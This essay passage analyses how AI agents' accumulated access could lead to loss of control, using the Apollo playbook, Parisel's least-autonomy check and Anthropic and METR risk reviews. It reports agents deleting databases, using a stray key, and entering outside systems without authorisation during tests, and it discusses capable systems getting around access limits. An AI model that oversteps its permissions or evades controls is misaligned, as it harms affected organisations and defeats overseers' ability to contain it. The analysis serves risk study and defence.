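The agents at Replit and PocketOS destroyed records that somebody could restore or rebuild. Some researchers worry about far worse failures, which could do severe or irreversible harm to many people. An AI system that could fail this way is critical, partly because of what it can access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, lists access and "criticality" among the main environmental factors that affect the risk of losing control of AI. Criticality is the importance of the systems an AI works with, such as energy grids, financial systems and cloud platforms. The same model could therefore be fairly harmless in a hotel's booking system but critical in a power company's control room.

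People can make an AI system critical without deciding to, because its access builds up through many small grants and perhaps nobody checks whether the combined access has become dangerous.

### A state of vulnerability

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. They expect growing access to lead eventually to a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could obtain by itself, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.

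The paper defines "loss of control" as events that do great damage and are difficult or impossible to contain, up to human extinction. It calls smaller events "deviations". The cut-off between the two is the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. By this standard, the database deletions of 2025 and 2026 were all deviations.

People could create the vulnerable state by giving a system wide permissions in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, perhaps because they misjudge the risk or feel they have to keep up with competitors. A capable system could also create it by getting around its limits. In either case, the harm also requires a malfunction, which could be an ordinary fault or misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from those its developers intended. Stix and colleagues compare the vulnerable state to a powder keg and the malfunction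 to a spark. They don't think solving misalignment would make the vulnerable state safe, because ordinary faults would remain.

They accept that nobody knows when society will cross the threshold. Even after it does, a system might gather resources for some time without doing visible harm, and people might not know whether safeguards or luck had prevented a disaster.

The most disputable claim Stix and colleagues make is that a state of vulnerability would probably lead to a loss of control sooner or later. They base it on tracing possible futures, most of which end badly, but they don't estimate how likely each one is. The claim is right if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 70 years is 1 − 0.99^70, or about 51%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But if the risk started at 1% and halved every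 year, the total chance would stay below 2%. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards can improve faster than access and capability grow. Stix and colleagues doubt that they can, because they expect economic pressure to keep widening access even if organisations are careful at first.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering to the same problem. It lists granting an AI system access as an action that can itself be unsafe. Under this approach, an organisation would analyse a new permission before granting it, much as a chemical plant analyses a change to its pipes before making it.

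### How modest grants combine across agents

A review of one agent's permissions can miss a danger that arises only when they are combined with another agent's. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes checking all of an organisation's agents together. In Parisel's model, one agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own permissions and those of every agent it may influence, directly or through a chain of other agents.

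Suppose a water company has twelve pumps and three agents:

| Agent | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Repair requests | The maintenance calendar |
| Permit agent | The calendar and pump readings | Shutdown permits |
| Control agent | Permits and pump readings | The switches of pumps that have a permit |

Each grant looks modest. The planner can't operate a pump, and the control agent can't switch one off without a permit. Suppose the planner mistakenly schedules all twelve inspections for the same night. The permit agent finds each job on the calendar and issues twelve permits. The control agent then switches off twelve pumps, and the town loses its water even though no agent has exceeded its permissions.

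The permission that completes such a chain may be the least alarming one. If an employee had always kept the calendar, the other two agents might have worked safely for years. The system would become critical when a manager gave that task to an agent, and few companies would send that decision for a safety review.

Parisel's check begins by measuring the distance between two different resources:

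d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources (0 for the whole company, 1 for a department), and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for their sensitivity. Suppose F is 1.5 for every pair. The repair requests and calendar belong to the planning department, and the other resources belong to the control room. The calendar and the pump readings are 1.5 × 1/2 = 0.75 apart, while the permits and the pump readings are 1.5 × 1/8 = 0.1875 apart.

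A link between two agents counts if the greatest distance between anything one can write and anything the other can read reaches a threshold. If the company sets the threshold at 0.15, both links count, and the planner's effective autonomy includes the pump switches.

The company also limits the distance any one agent's permissions may cover. If the limit is 0.8, all three agents pass. But the check still flags the permit agent and the control agent as a pair, because the permit agent can influence the control agent and its permits unlock the control agent's switches. In Parisel's own example, two pairs of agents fail for similar reasons, even though each agent is within its limit.

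The distance limit can't detect such a chain by itself because, under the formula, a chain of agents linked only by shared records never covers a greater distance than its widest single agent. The rule about approvals does detect the danger, but only if somebody has recorded that permits unlock the switches.

Parisel also acknowledges that the distance measure treats reading a resource the same as deleting it, and that the sensitivity labels cover confidentiality and integrity but not physical safety, which matters most to a water company. A flagged pair is a reason to review the design but doesn't prove that the agents could complete the harmful act. Parisel has not yet measured how many of these warnings would be false alarms in a real organisation.

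Once the company knows about the chain, it can easily break it, for example by having the control system block any command to run fewer than eight pumps, whatever the permits allow. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) proposes a general way to find such limits. Analysts start with a harmful action, list the access it requires, and remove permissions that the harmful action needs but the correct one doesn't. In the paper's illustration, removing two permissions stops an AI system from overclassifying information and from possibly leaking secrets to someone without clearance. The method depends on analysts thinking of the harmful action first.

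### Why the danger may be overstated

Accumulated access has an important safety advantage over many other hazards because its owner can revoke it. When thieves had Drift's tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce stopped them by revoking the tokens. Managed identities let an administrator revoke access for one agent at a time.

The damage so far has also been local and mostly repairable. Even the main exception, the reported loss of the Swedish television season, didn't endanger anyone. This record is reassuring about agents that manage websites and bookings, but much less so about agents in critical infrastructure, where a rare disaster might not occur in a year or two of experience.

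Agents with access to separate systems would need a common aim and a way to coordinate before they could act as one power. If 10,000 companies each give an agent access to their own systems, the total access is enormous, but no single agent can use all of it. For example, a hotel's agent can't order a water company's agent to switch off the pumps.

That is a good reply to the fear of a takeover by today's business agents, but agents can also fail together without coordinating. If thousands of them run on the same model and an update makes it misread a common instruction, many companies could suffer the same failure on the same day. Parisel's check wouldn't reveal this risk, because it covers the links between agents, not the model they share.

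Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that unreliability also protects against a sudden AI takeover for now, since agents' reliability lags far behind their capabilities. Skorburg expects this gap to close, mostly as people rebuild their work around AI, and worries more about this change than about an AI rebellion. It would also weaken the argument that owners can revoke access. The water company can cancel its control agent's credential in a minute, but this is safe only if the company still has staff who know how to run the pumps.

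### Access that nobody granted

A more pessimistic objection is that a capable agent may not need to be given access. During tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute.

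For such agents, a list of granted permissions is only a lower bound on what they can do. A company could pass every access review and still have an agent that can reach systems not on the list. The Anthropic models were taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they would do it in ordinary work.

The access an agent is granted still matters because it determines where the agent starts. The PocketOS agent could read a file containing a working key, so it didn't have to break into anything. Without stray keys, an agent would have to find and exploit a real weakness, which is harder and gives defenders a chance to notice. Stix and colleagues expect limits on access to reduce the risk now and in the near future, but not indefinitely. They think much more advanced systems might get around the limits or persuade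 people to remove them.

### Why the risk is low for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings. The company's rating of this risk rose from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess is that Anthropic is right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR calls the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubts that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on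 Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change.

Anthropic is more confident in its safeguards. In its report, it judges that they would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about, including irreversible harm from agents working inside the company. For a hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does, it calls prevention only "somewhat likely". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company also disclosed a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

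If METR is right, the protection could disappear without anyone granting new access. A company that replaces the model behind an agent normally keeps the agent's credentials, so permissions that were safe with a weaker model may become dangerous after a routine upgrade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR, 2026). Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Companies should therefore review an agent's access after every change of model, as well as after every new grant.

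### What would favour each side

Several observations would make the argument about accumulated access stronger or weaker:

| Observation | Result that would increase the concern | Result that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A company tries to list and cancel all its agents' access | Some agents keep working, or essential services stop | Staff finish within hours and take over the work |
| Researchers track the worst losses for several years | Losses spread to essential services | Losses stay within single companies |
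| A widely used model develops a fault | Many organisations suffer the same damage at once | Local limits stop the damage in most places |
| Auditors apply a check like Parisel's to real companies | Short chains often lead to severe harm | Such chains are rare and easy to break |
| Outside evaluators explain why risk is low | Models still lack the necessary capabilities | Safeguards have held against capable models |

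Cancelling all access is the most practical test because a company can run it as a drill. Suppose its register lists 400 agent credentials and its staff can cancel 50 an hour. They would finish in eight hours, but any credential missing from the register would still work. The company would also have to watch for agents that remained active and check that people could do the agents' essential work.

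Companies are slow to replace old and leaked keys. This is discouraging, but it doesn't show how fast a company could act in an emergency, when it might be willing to break some systems.

Even a successful drill would give reassurance only about harm that develops slowly. If all of a town's pumps had stopped, cancelling the agent's access within hours would be too late. Where a single action could do that much damage, the company needs a limit in place before the agent makes its request.
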